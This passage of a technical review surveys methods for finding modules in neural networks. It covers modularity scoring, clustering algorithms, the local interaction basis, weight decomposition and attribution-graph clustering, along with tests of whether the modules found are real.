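B_ij = A_ij − k_i k_j/2W

A_ij is the strength of the edge between units i and j, and the second term is its expected strength. The method finds the eigenvector of B with the largest eigenvalue, then puts units with positive entries in one module and units with negative entries in the other. For the five-unit graph, the entries are roughly 0.47, 0.44, −0.53, −0.53 and 0.15, which gives {1,2,5} and {3,4}. The small entry for unit 5 shows that it belongs only weakly to its module.

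The method then splits each module again until no further split raises Q. Each split has to use the original edge totals, because deleting the edges between modules would change the number of edges expected by chance. Newman also moves individual units between modules to raise Q further. On a network of 27,519 physicists, the combined method reached a Q of 0.723, compared with 0.668 for a greedy algorithm.

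Lange and colleagues started similarly with their digit-recognition networks, then ran a Monte Carlo search. At each step, they picked a random neuron, calculated Q for every module it could join, including a new one, and chose one of these modules at random, strongly favoring high scores. Accepting occasional small losses in Q let the search escape partitions that no single move could improve. Neither stage alone reliably matched the two combined.

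The popular Louvain algorithm starts with every unit in its own module and moves units one at a time to whichever module raises the score most. When no move helps, it turns each module into a single node and repeats the process. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that a unit connecting two halves of a module can move out, leaving the halves in the same module with no link between them. In their tests, up to 25% of modules were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

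The Leiden algorithm adds a step that can split modules before turning them into nodes. The algorithm guarantees that each module is connected, and repeated runs reach a partition that can't be improved by moving any group of units out of its module. That partition still isn't guaranteed to have the highest possible Q.

A genetic algorithm instead keeps many partitions at once, then alters and combines the best ones. The 2022 proposal suggests this method for information exchange, where each evaluation requires many runs of the network. It also suggests using a measure that takes less compute for most of the search and occasionally checking the results with the full measure.

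Many partitions may score almost equally well, whatever the algorithm. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that in a network of 20 equal groups, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005. There are at least 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to combine such groups. In three real metabolic networks, high-scoring partitions disagreed about which nodes belonged to the largest modules. It is therefore worth running a search several times and trusting only the groupings that recur.

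### Choices left to the user

#### Number and size of modules

Filan and colleagues got similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but not with 2. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* that Q, which seems to avoid the need to choose a number of clusters, can miss modules below a size that depends on the whole network.

Good and colleagues describe a ring of 24 groups, each with five fully connected nodes and one edge to each neighbouring group. Keeping the groups separate gives a Q of 0.8674, but merging neighbours in pairs gives 0.8712. Merging raises Q because the single edge between neighbours exceeds the 22 × 22/528 = 0.92 edges expected by chance between any two groups. With 20 groups in the ring, keeping them separate would score higher. Whether two groups merge can therefore depend on how many others the network contains.

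*Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that one false edge could have the same effect, which matters when the edges are noisy estimates of interaction. In Good and colleagues' example, the problem disappears if the same total strength between groups is spread evenly over all pairs of groups. Dense interaction graphs may therefore suffer less from it than sparse ones.

A common remedy is to multiply the chance term in Q by a resolution parameter γ, where higher values give more modules. The five-unit graph is a single module when γ is below 0.37 and splits into {1,2,5} and {3,4} between 0.37 and 2. Just above 2, unit 5 becomes a separate module. But *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) finds that when modules vary realistically in size, a value of γ that keeps small modules separate tends to split large ones.

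The constant Potts model avoids the resolution limit by replacing the chance term with a fixed cost for every pair of units in the same module:

Σ [w_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2]

where n_c is the number of units in module c. For the five-unit graph, it isolates unit 5 when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and gives {1,2}, {3,4} and {5} when γ is between 0.5 and 4. It never singles out {1,2,5} and {3,4} as the best partition.

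#### The baseline

A positive Q is weak evidence of modules, because a search can find high-scoring partitions even in random graphs. *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* therefore estimates the Q expected from a random graph and requires real data to exceed it. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026) notes that this expected Q depends on the graph's size and average number of connections.

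Q is also hard to compare between networks. A network of two completely separate modules of equal strength scores 0.5, while a network of ten scores 0.9, although both are perfectly modular.

It is unclear what "chance" should mean for a neural network. The usual baseline allows any unit to connect to any other, but a network's layers rule out many connections. Lange and colleagues also doubt that a baseline designed for random connections suits a graph of functional similarity. Untrained networks of the same design are a more relevant comparison.

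#### Direction and overlap

The formula for Q above ignores the direction of edges, so it treats b's effect on y2 like an effect of y2 on b. To keep the direction, one can base the expected strength of an edge on its source's total output and its target's total input. IIT 4.0 goes further by allowing a partition to cut a part's inputs, its outputs or both. A system then counts as integrated only if every part both affects the rest and responds to it. No feedforward network meets this condition, so its measured integration is zero, however strongly its units interact.

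A partition also forces each unit into one module, even if two modules use it. Balduzzi and Tononi instead look for groups with more integrated information than any larger group containing them. These groups can overlap, and a small, tightly integrated group can sit inside a larger, looser one. Another option is to let a unit belong partly to several modules. Lange and colleagues found that this sometimes gave the highest Q, although they assigned each unit to a single module in their experiments.

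### Groups that pairwise measurements miss

No partitioning method can recover interactions that are missing from the graph. Suppose a network has six units, a1, a2, a3 and b1, b2, b3. Units a1, a2, b1 and b2 are independent coin tosses, a3 is the exclusive-or of a1 and a2 (1 if they differ and 0 if they match), and b3 is the exclusive-or of b1 and b2. As in the earlier example with two coins, no two units share any information, so a graph of pairwise shared information has no edges and gives no basis for choosing one partition over another.

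Measuring mutual information between groups reveals the modules. The three a units share 0 bits with the three b units. Moving a3 into the second group raises the mutual information between the groups to 1 bit, because a1 and a2 together determine a3. Queyranne's algorithm would find the correct division because it evaluates whole groups.

Pairwise interventions can fail here too, since the interventional information from a1 to a3 is zero unless we also hold a2 fixed. Second derivatives detect this case but can miss larger groups of interacting variables. If three independent variables are each 1 or −1 equally often and an output is their product, the second derivative with respect to any two equals the third variable, which averages to zero.

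Lange and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise measures can miss such groups, but argue that clustering by pairs is often enough to find independent groups. They also tried comparing whole groups of neurons directly, but the results depended heavily on group size. The researchers saw no obvious way to correct for this without favouring large or small modules.

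## A full attempt on trained networks: the local interaction basis

The local interaction basis combines many of these ideas in one procedure. Bushnaq and colleagues developed it in 2024 at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It chooses new directions for each layer so that directions in neighbouring layers interact as little as possible. It then measures the remaining interactions and divides the resulting graph into modules. They tried it on networks trained for arithmetic, images and language. It gave some useful results on the first two but found no modules in the language models.

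### Choosing the directions

The procedure treats a network as a simple sequence of layers. In a transformer, this means passing the residual stream along beside each component. Every layer also gets a unit that is always 1, so that biases become ordinary weights. The procedure then works backwards from the last layer, choosing directions in two stages:

1. **Principal components.** Subtract each activation's average, then rotate the activations so that they are uncorrelated, with as much of the variation as possible along the first direction, as much of the rest as possible along the second, and so on. Drop directions that hardly vary and rescale the others to have a variance of 1.
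2. **Singular vectors.** For each input, calculate the Jacobian J of the next layer's chosen directions with respect to the current ones. Average JᵀJ over the inputs and rotate to the eigenvectors of the result, which are the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked together. Drop directions with eigenvalues near zero, because they don't affect the next layer. Multiply each of the others by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that directions with more influence get larger values.

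The last layer goes through only the first stage, without the rescaling.

In the two-track network with w = 0, b and c each have a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.2. The principal components of the hidden layer are therefore u and v, the scaled sum and difference of b and c, with variances of 0.45 and 0.05. The outputs copy b and c, so they have the same components, and the second stage changes nothing. The procedure finds two separate chains, but they carry the sum and difference of the tracks rather than the individual tracks.

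With w = 0.1, the tracks are linked and the directions shift slightly, but there are still two chains with no edge between them. The same happens in any linear network, however densely its neurons connect, because singular vectors pair each incoming direction with one outgoing direction. Edges between chains can therefore appear only in a nonlinear network, whose Jacobian varies with the input. No single rotation is ideal for every input in such a network, and Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved that theirs gives the sparsest interactions over a whole dataset.

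### From directions to modules

To measure how much direction j in one layer affects direction i in the next, they used integrated gradients:

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) ∫₀¹ [∂F_i/∂z_j at z = αf(x)] dα

Here f(x) is the list of values in the first layer on input x, and F calculates the next layer from them. The formula scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual values, averages the derivative along the way and multiplies that average by the value of direction j. The contributions from all the directions then add up to the actual value of F_i.

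The neuron max(0, 2b + 2c − 3) from the section on derivatives outputs 1 when b and c are both 1, with contributions of 2 from b, 2 from c and −3 from the constant unit. On every other input, it outputs 0 and all the contributions are zero.

The strength of an edge is the root mean square of its contributions over the dataset:

E_ij = √(average of A_ij(x)²)

Squaring stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling. If b and c are both 1 on 45% of inputs, as in the two-track network, the edge from b to this neuron has a strength of 2 × √0.45, or about 1.34.

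The researchers then tested which edges matter. To remove an edge, they calculated the target with the source set to zero, but everything else in that layer with the source intact. They removed edges from weakest to strongest and searched for the fewest edges they could keep while the network's performance stayed close to the original. The strength of the weakest edge they had to keep gave a cutoff, ε.

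They then replaced each strength with log(E_ij/ε), following the logarithmic rule for narrow interfaces, and used the Leiden algorithm to look for the partition with the highest modularity score, Q. They would have preferred to count how many nodes one must remove to disconnect two modules, but this was too slow to compute.

### Modular addition

The first test used small transformers that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Networks tend to solve this task by treating numbers as angles on a circle. At frequency 49, for example, adding 1 turns the angle by 49/113 of a full circle. A network uses several frequencies to make the answer clearer. The calculations for different frequencies should not need to interact much until the end, so each frequency is a natural candidate for a module.

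Bushnaq and colleagues trained five such networks from different random starting points. In one, the modules mostly separated the three main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. But the researchers selected this network because its graph was the simplest, and they lowered the resolution parameter from 1 to 0.5 to get this result. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the clustering was not reliable.

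The directions in the local interaction basis were only slightly better than principal components alone. The researchers inspected the first 25 directions of each kind in the middle layer of each of the five networks. In total, 14 principal components seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 directions in the local interaction basis. The local interaction basis also needed fewer edges across the attention layer in every network, but across the feedforward layer in only three of the five.

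They also counted how many of the leading directions mostly followed a single frequency. Principal components did at least as well in four of the five networks. Taking derivatives of the final layer instead of the next one, as in an earlier version of the method, made little difference. In one network, the two versions needed 131 and 133 edges across the attention layer and 82 each across the feedforward layer.

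### Image classification

The second test used networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each, trained to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. In the network examined most closely, about 25 edges between each pair of neighbouring layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Between the two hidden layers, this is less than 1% of the 3,600 possible edges. The local interaction basis needed fewer edges than principal components did in every layer of all five networks.

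One direction in each layer carried most of the distinction between animals and vehicles, and strong edges linked these directions from the pixels to the output. The direction in the final layer ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the full network. Principal components spread the distinction over several directions.

The label "animal" or "vehicle" explained only 54% of the variation along this direction, so the direction might also have had another function. To check, the researchers set the value along the direction to its average for each photograph's correct category. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This intervention gives the network part of the answer, but that would not help unless later layers used the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

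These were weak classifiers, with accuracies of 46.6% to 48.4%. A linear model of the pixels reaches about 41%, so the networks may have relied mostly on cues such as colour and brightness.

### Language models

The method did not work on GPT-2 small. The researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the edges in a layer without raising the loss by more than 0.1, but they could do the same with principal components, and they regarded 0.1 as a fairly large increase. The remaining graph was still dense, since even 5% of the possible edges between two sets of 768 directions is about 29,000 edges.

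Position in the text explained about 97% of the variation in the first four directions. Most of the other directions the researchers examined had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its moderate responses. The graph gave no evidence of modules.

Results were somewhat better on TinyStories-1M, a model with about a million parameters trained on simple stories. In this model's attention and feedforward layers, the local interaction basis was consistently sparser than principal components. However, the researchers had used about 10 million tokens of text to calculate its Jacobians, compared with 512,000 for GPT-2 small, so they could not tell whether the improvement came from the size of the model or the amount of data. They did not repeat the test on GPT-2 with more text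 because they thought a similar improvement would still leave its graph too dense to be useful.

#### Why it may have failed

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, a network can store three features in two dimensions by placing them 120 degrees apart, provided that they are rarely active together. A rotation gives a layer at most as many directions as it has neurons, so it cannot give each of the three features its own axis. The researchers knew superposition was possible but chose to test the simpler assumption first, that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

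Superposition can't explain every problem. In the modular addition networks, many directions corresponded to single frequencies, but the clustering still failed to separate the frequencies reliably. The choice of layers may also have contributed, because the GPT-2 graph had nodes before and after each feedforward layer but none for the neurons inside it. Later work on Llama 3.1 8B found that circuits made of feedforward neurons were much smaller than circuits made of the feedforward layers' outputs.

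### Allowing more features than dimensions

Jacobian sparse autoencoders keep the goal of sparse interactions but drop the limit on the number of features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the input to a feedforward layer and another on its output. Each had tens of thousands of features, with 32 active at a time. They trained the pair to minimize

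reconstruction errors + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

where J_ij is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j, k is the number of active features and λ sets the size of the penalty. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, but only the 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries between active features can be nonzero. Training a pair therefore took only about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

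A moderate penalty made the Jacobian much sparser with little loss of accuracy. Training for sparse interactions might produce them in any network, so Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model with random weights. The trained model's Jacobian was sparser, and the penalty had a larger effect on it. This suggests that at least some of the sparsity comes from what the model has learned.

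They also addressed the objection that a derivative describes only small changes. When they subtracted 1 from an active input feature, whose value is typically about 2.5, the derivative closely predicted the size of the change in an output feature for 97.7% of pairs.

These results support the idea that a larger set of features can reveal sparse interactions that a rotation misses. But the method handles one feedforward layer at a time, and Farnik and colleagues did not try to divide the features into modules.

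### Splitting the weights instead

Several of the researchers who developed the local interaction basis then turned to splitting a network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first method to split the weights into simple components with only a few needed for any one input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method was practical only for toy models.

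*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reduced the computation required by using the smaller read-and-write pieces described earlier, called rank-one pieces. It learns which pieces are necessary for an input by removing random amounts of the rest. In one toy network, each piece of the input matrices handled a single input feature, while 50 pieces of the output matrices were always active together, which suggested that they formed one larger component. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to transformers.

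The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which split a whole language model with 67 million parameters, searches for the most damaging combinations of removals instead of relying only on random ones. This matters if two pieces cancel. Removing both might leave the output unchanged, but removing either alone would alter it, so the method should count both as necessary. The damage, measured as the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40 after 320. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

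#### Decomposing only part of what a model does

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) split only the weights that a chosen set of inputs uses and put everything else into one catch-all component. On the same 67-million-parameter model, they extracted 1,638 pieces that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model that kept only those pieces still predicted CSS fairly well but failed on other languages.

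They also studied two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Decomposing both lines together gave 77 pieces. Of these, 18 matched only pieces found by decomposing the first line by itself, 19 matched only pieces from the second, and 32 matched pieces from both. The two completions thus used some separate pieces but shared many others.

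In a larger model with 12 blocks, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the pieces specific to one line, and the model stopped completing that line, with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the directions that two pairs of pieces write to, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The decomposition was not trained to make such swaps possible, so this is good evidence that the pieces do what they seem to. However, these are short memorised phrases, and the method may miss duplicate mechanisms because a few of them may be enough to reproduce the output.

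#### Measuring how pieces interact

A list of pieces is not yet a partition into modules, which also requires a measure of how the pieces affect one another. *Weights Read and Write Features* proposes one:

interaction(1, 2) = average(g₂e₁) × ⟨u₁, v₂⟩

Here e₁ is the amount that piece 1 writes, and g₂ is 1 when piece 2 is active and 0 otherwise. The last term is the dot product of the direction that piece 1 writes and the direction that piece 2 reads. The score is therefore large if the pieces are active on the same inputs and the second reads what the first writes. It can miss an interaction if e₁ is positive on some inputs and negative on others, because these values may cancel in the average.

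The researchers split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and used this score to study the task with Mary and John. They found that pieces that detect repeated names feed a later head that helps the model avoid the repeated name. Removing one pair of pieces from that head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. The researchers used the score to rank connections, not to divide the whole graph into modules.

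Their method trains each piece together with a feature of the activations, and it learns from the output of each matrix instead of the output of the whole model. This makes it easier to use on large models. In a test on one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, a language model judge had to pick out an example that did not belong to a piece. It succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 22% for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues and 20% for guessing.

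### Clustering attribution graphs

Other researchers keep the neurons or features and cluster the ones that contribute to a model's answers. An attribution graph shows which of these contributed to a particular output and how they affected one another. Researchers used to sort its nodes into groups by hand, but several methods now automate this:

- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features that have the same role and the same name, such as those that respond most strongly to "Texas".
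- *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) asks a language model to sort the 50 most influential features by meaning. The instructions forbid groups based on grammar.
- ADAG, the method of Arora and colleagues, clusters neurons that respond to the same words and affect the output in similar ways.

Arora and colleagues tested their clusters on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas by setting the neurons in each cluster to zero. Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a cluster for capital cities, it gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%, as if it had identified the state but not gone on to find its capital. Without a cluster linking Dallas to Texas, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

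These clusters have recognisable functions, but the method groups neurons by similarity rather than interaction. The neurons that identify Texas must affect those that produce "Austin", yet the method tends to put them in different clusters because they do different things. Finding a module that performs the whole calculation would also require clustering the edges between these groups.

The largest search so far, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, uses another measure. For each of 10 million prompts, the researchers recorded the five neurons in each layer whose activation multiplied by its gradient was largest. They joined two neurons if they were recorded on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict, then used the Leiden algorithm with the constant Potts model to find communities. No single resolution suited every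 behaviour, so they combined the results from six resolutions.

The table compares what these methods treat as a part, how they relate the parts and the largest models they have reached.

| Method | Part | What relates the parts | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local interaction basis | Direction, at most one per dimension | Integrated gradients between layers | GPT-2 small |
| Jacobian sparse autoencoders | Autoencoder feature | Derivatives across a feedforward layer | Pythia-410m, one layer at a time |
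| Attribution-based decomposition | Full-size component of the weights | Being needed for the same input | Toy models |
| Stochastic decomposition | Rank-one piece of a weight matrix | Effect of random removals | One layer of GPT-2 small |
| Adversarial decomposition | Rank-one piece | Effect of the most damaging removals | Whole model, 67 million parameters |
| Targeted decomposition | Rank-one piece used by chosen inputs | Effect of the most damaging removals | 12 blocks, 85 million parameters without embeddings |
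| Read-write decomposition | Rank-one piece paired with a feature | Overlap of writing and reading directions | All of GPT-2 small; one matrix of Qwen-3-8B |
| ADAG | Neuron | Similar causes and effects | Qwen3 32B |
| Neuron communities | Neuron | Importance on the same prompts | Llama 3.1 8B |

One of the communities helps the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons, each in a different layer. Removing them gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original predictions. Keeping these six and removing nearly all the other feedforward neurons in the same layers gave a median of only 0.053.

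The neurons in this community mostly duplicate one another. Removing any one of them had little effect, even though the strongest could perform most of the community's function alone. But in a community that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The same clustering method can therefore group neurons that back each other up or neurons that depend on a critical member.

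Communities of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled communities. The figure fell to 3.3% when a community had to account for at least 12 layers. Grammatical communities were 2.9% of those the researchers classified but explained 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained, so a method that excludes grammatical groups would miss some of the most widely used ones.

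The search covers only feedforward neurons at the last position in each prompt. On "2+5=", for example, it could find neurons that add the numbers at the end, but not the neurons that process them at earlier positions.

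## Checking whether the modules found are real

A clustering algorithm will divide any graph, so a partition alone is not evidence that a network has modules. Researchers can check the partition by comparing it with controls, testing the same method on modules they planted, repeating the search, removing whole modules, or using the modules to predict the network's behavior on new data. These tests catch different errors, so a partition can pass one and fail another.

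### Comparison with untrained networks and random groups

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same design shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the starting weights. Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with both untrained networks and copies with shuffled weights, and the two comparisons sometimes gave different results. Before pruning, penalties on the weights made small fully connected networks divide more cleanly in absolute terms but less cleanly relative to their shuffled copies. Larger image networks trained without pruning divided no more cleanly than untrained ones.

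An earlier version of that work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), included another control, in which networks were trained on random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and, after pruning, clustered no better than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and after pruning all ten clustered better than all of their 320 shuffles. Their average normalised cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained to recognise clothes. Learning therefore seems to make weights cluster even when the task has no natural parts.

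One can test the groups in a partition by comparing them with random groups, as Hod and colleagues did when they removed clusters of neurons. They reasoned that each module in an ideal modular network would do something necessary that no other module does, so removing it would harm performance, a property they called importance. Each module would also do only one thing, so its neurons would respond to related features, which they called coherence.

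They compared each group with 19 random ones and converted its rank into a number p, from 0.025 if it was more important than all 19 to 0.975 if it was less important than all of them. They then combined the n groups in a network:

F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Random groups give an F of about 0.98. The table shows results for groups based on connection weights across the whole network. In the last column, 1 means that a typical group is as important as a random one.

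| Network | F for importance | Typical importance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| VGG (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

F can be high even if most groups are unimportant, because the logarithm gives extra weight to the few best ranks. If half the groups were more important than all 19 random groups and the other half were less important than all 19, F would be 1.86. This explains how the CIFAR-10 network can have a high F although its typical group was less important than a random one.

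Hod and colleagues measured coherence by generating, for each group, an image that activated it as strongly as possible. The groups usually responded more strongly than random ones, which suggests that their neurons detect related features. But removing a group rarely concentrated the damage on particular classes, and often spread it more evenly than removing a random group did. They presented their method as a way to find groups worth studying, since it does not identify a group's task or how the groups work together.

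### Recovering planted modules

Nobody knows where the module boundaries should be in an ordinary network, so beating random groups does not show that a method puts them in the right place. Researchers can test this by planting modules in a network, as Hintze and Adami did when they joined ten separately trained digit detectors. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) induces modules in networks that learn from rewards and then tries to detect them. It reports that the Louvain algorithm has limitations on neural networks because they differ from the networks the algorithm usually handles.

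The choice between planting connections and planting functions matters. Filan and colleagues planted connections by giving each hidden neuron one of c tags before training. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and the weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). With four tags and β = 0.5, for example, this halves the weights between groups and multiplies those within a group by 2.5, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. The trained networks were more clusterable, with little loss of accuracy.

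But planting separate groups of connections in a network does not guarantee that the groups will have separate functions. Béna and Goodman built networks with two groups of neurons, which specialised only weakly unless there were almost no connections between them. When specialisation is weak, a method that finds the two groups from their connections has recovered what the researchers planted, but a method that finds no functional division may also be right.

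A method can also pass this test because the planted modules are unusually clean. A harder version would add cross-connections, duplicate neurons and correlated inputs until the method fails. Correlated inputs alone are enough to make ordinary mutual information misleading, as in the two-track network.

### Stability across data, seeds and measures

If modules are real, a repeated search should find roughly the same ones. The simplest check is to run the search on two samples of data from the same network and count the pairs of units that both partitions put together or both keep apart. For the five-unit graph, the partitions {1,2,5} / {3,4} and {1,2} / {3,4,5} agree on 6 of the 10 pairs, only slightly more than the average of 5.2 for random partitions with groups of these sizes.

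Networks trained from different random seeds are harder to compare, because neuron 12 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in another. Researchers have to match modules by what they do, or compare only summaries such as their number and size. The local interaction basis did poorly on this test, giving reasonably clear modules in only one of five modular addition networks.

Modules can also change while a network runs. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation at each time step in recurrent networks and found that it fell as soon as densely connected groups began to communicate, and kept falling when the inputs were noisy. Averaging over all time steps could therefore hide a division that exists only at the start.

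A biased method can make the same mistake every time, so a stable result doesn't prove that the modules are correct. For example, if two inputs are always correlated, a method based on correlation will keep grouping the neurons that copy them.

#### Comparisons between measures

Using a different measure is one way to expose such a bias. In 2022, researchers studying modularity suggested that others train a very small network, apply several measures and see which gave similar partitions. They had already found that measures based on weights and on derivatives could disagree about whether a network was modular.

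Researchers have now made several of these comparisons, though not always in response to the list:

- **Activations and derivatives.** This is the comparison of upstream and downstream measures by Lange and colleagues, also from 2022.
- **Connections and activity.** *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates Q for both in the same recurrent networks. It also scores how far two groups connect to different outputs and how far their activity follows different outputs.
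- **Connections and function.** Béna and Goodman compared Q with three measures of specialisation, which broadly agreed with one another.

Another proposal on the list is to try to build networks that score highly on a measure without being modular in the intended sense. Training networks to have few connections between groups, described below, comes close to this. The most relevant comparison for choosing a definition would test interventional information against weights, derivatives and ordinary mutual information on the same trained network, but no published study appears to have done this.

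### Removing whole modules

In an ablation test, removing a group shows whether it is necessary for a task, and removing everything else shows whether it is sufficient. A group can be sufficient but not necessary if another can replace it, and necessary but not sufficient if it performs one step of a longer calculation. A double dissociation, as in the work of Saha and colleagues, is stronger evidence than either result alone.

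Csordás and colleagues applied both tests to weights in 2021. To find which weights a trained network needs for a task, they gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. They trained only these probabilities to preserve performance on the task, with a penalty for keeping weights. This produced a mask that keeps some weights and removes the rest.

Running the network with only the kept weights tests whether they are sufficient. Inverting the mask removes them and tests whether they are necessary.

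Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks specialise, meaning they use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse modules, meaning they use the same weights whenever a task requires the same function. In one experiment, networks had to either add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so the networks showed some specialisation. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

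However, the networks did not reuse modules. The recurrent network that added two pairs of numbers learned addition twice. A feedforward network did much the same, though less cleanly. Removing the weights for one sum cut accuracy on that sum to about 20% and left accuracy on the other at about 93%.

A third experiment made reuse easier by training networks to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. A new first layer could have undone the scrambling, allowing the later layers to be reused. Yet the tasks shared few weights until the network ran out of unused ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks cannot easily send data from different places to the same module, because the weights that route the data also transform it.

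#### A control for flexible tests

Learning a mask is a form of training, so a mask's success might reflect the search more than the original network. Béna and Goodman (2021) point out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that masks can find high-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights. They used masks only after checking that the masks worked substantially better on trained networks.

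They ran into the same problem when they retrained a network's output layer to see which digit each group of neurons had recognised. The retrained layer performed very well even when the recurrent weights were random, because the neurons still held a lot of information about the image. They solved this by passing each group's activity through only five neurons, enough to identify a digit but not to preserve much of the image. Untrained networks are therefore a useful control for tests of function as well as for clustering scores.

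### Predicting behaviour on new data

A correct division should also predict what happens on inputs that played no part in finding it. The strictest version uses only the modules and their interfaces:

1. Find the modules and interface variables on one dataset.
2. On new inputs, keep a module's interface variables at their actual values, but replace its other activations with ones from a different input.
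3. Check whether the rest of the network behaves as before.

If it does not, the interface is missing something. One can also replace each module with a simpler description and test the combined model's predictions.

New inputs need to include combinations that the original inputs lacked. Suppose that w = 0.1 in the two-track network and that x1 = x2 in all the original inputs. Then b always equals c, and the formula y2 = 1.1c predicts the second output perfectly without including any link between the tracks. But when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the formula gives 0 and the network gives 0.1. The correct description, y2 = c + 0.1b, works in both cases.

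Csordás and colleagues found a similar failure in larger networks. They trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then learned masks using a smaller set of commands in which "jump" appeared only on its own. The masked networks did poorly on combinations containing "jump", which the original networks could handle. In one network, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the move "jump". The network had apparently learned extra weights for particular combinations instead of one general rule, so a module found on simple commands was incomplete. Masks learned on easy maths problems also failed on some harder ones.

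Interventions can provide an even stronger test, as when Vigouroux and Sharkey made a language model exchange "np" and "pd".

Accurate predictions are informative only if the interfaces are much smaller than the modules, or if the descriptions of the modules are simpler than the original network, because a single module containing the whole network would also predict perfectly.

### Training networks to be modular

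Another approach is to force a network to be modular and see what changes. Lange and colleagues warned that training for a high Q could lock in accidental clusters from the start of training, because the clusters and the activity would reinforce each other. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, avoided the need to find clusters by choosing them in advance. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into equal groups, usually four, and measured

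C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

They then trained the network to minimize its ordinary loss minus λC, where λ sets how strongly training favors modularity. C is 1 if no connections cross between groups, and about 1/k for k random groups of equal size.

In the two-track network with w = 0.1, the output weights give C = 2/2.01 = 0.995. Rescaling b by ten, as in the first section, raises C to 0.9999, so C has the same weakness as other measures based on weights.

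Golechha and colleagues first looked for groups in networks trained without the penalty. Their best division of an image classifier into two groups had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random groups. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, their division into four groups had a C of 0.24, slightly below the average of 0.25 for random groups. At least one division must score 0.25 or higher, so the search missed a better one. These low scores are therefore weak evidence that ordinary networks lack modules.

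#### What the penalty changed

The penalty easily separated the chosen groups. With four groups, two rounds of fine-tuning raised Pythia's score from 0.24 to 0.97. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with no connections between groups, and seemed to use the same method as an ordinary transformer.

The penalty did not make the groups more specialised. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In the language model Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the groups did not specialise in different kinds of question with or without the penalty, and the modular version performed worse. In the modular version of GPT-2, no single group could produce the right answer alone on about 80% of examples, a larger share than in the ordinary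 version. Golechha and colleagues interpret another GPT-2 result in opposite ways in the main text and an appendix, so that result does not help settle whether the penalty increases specialisation.

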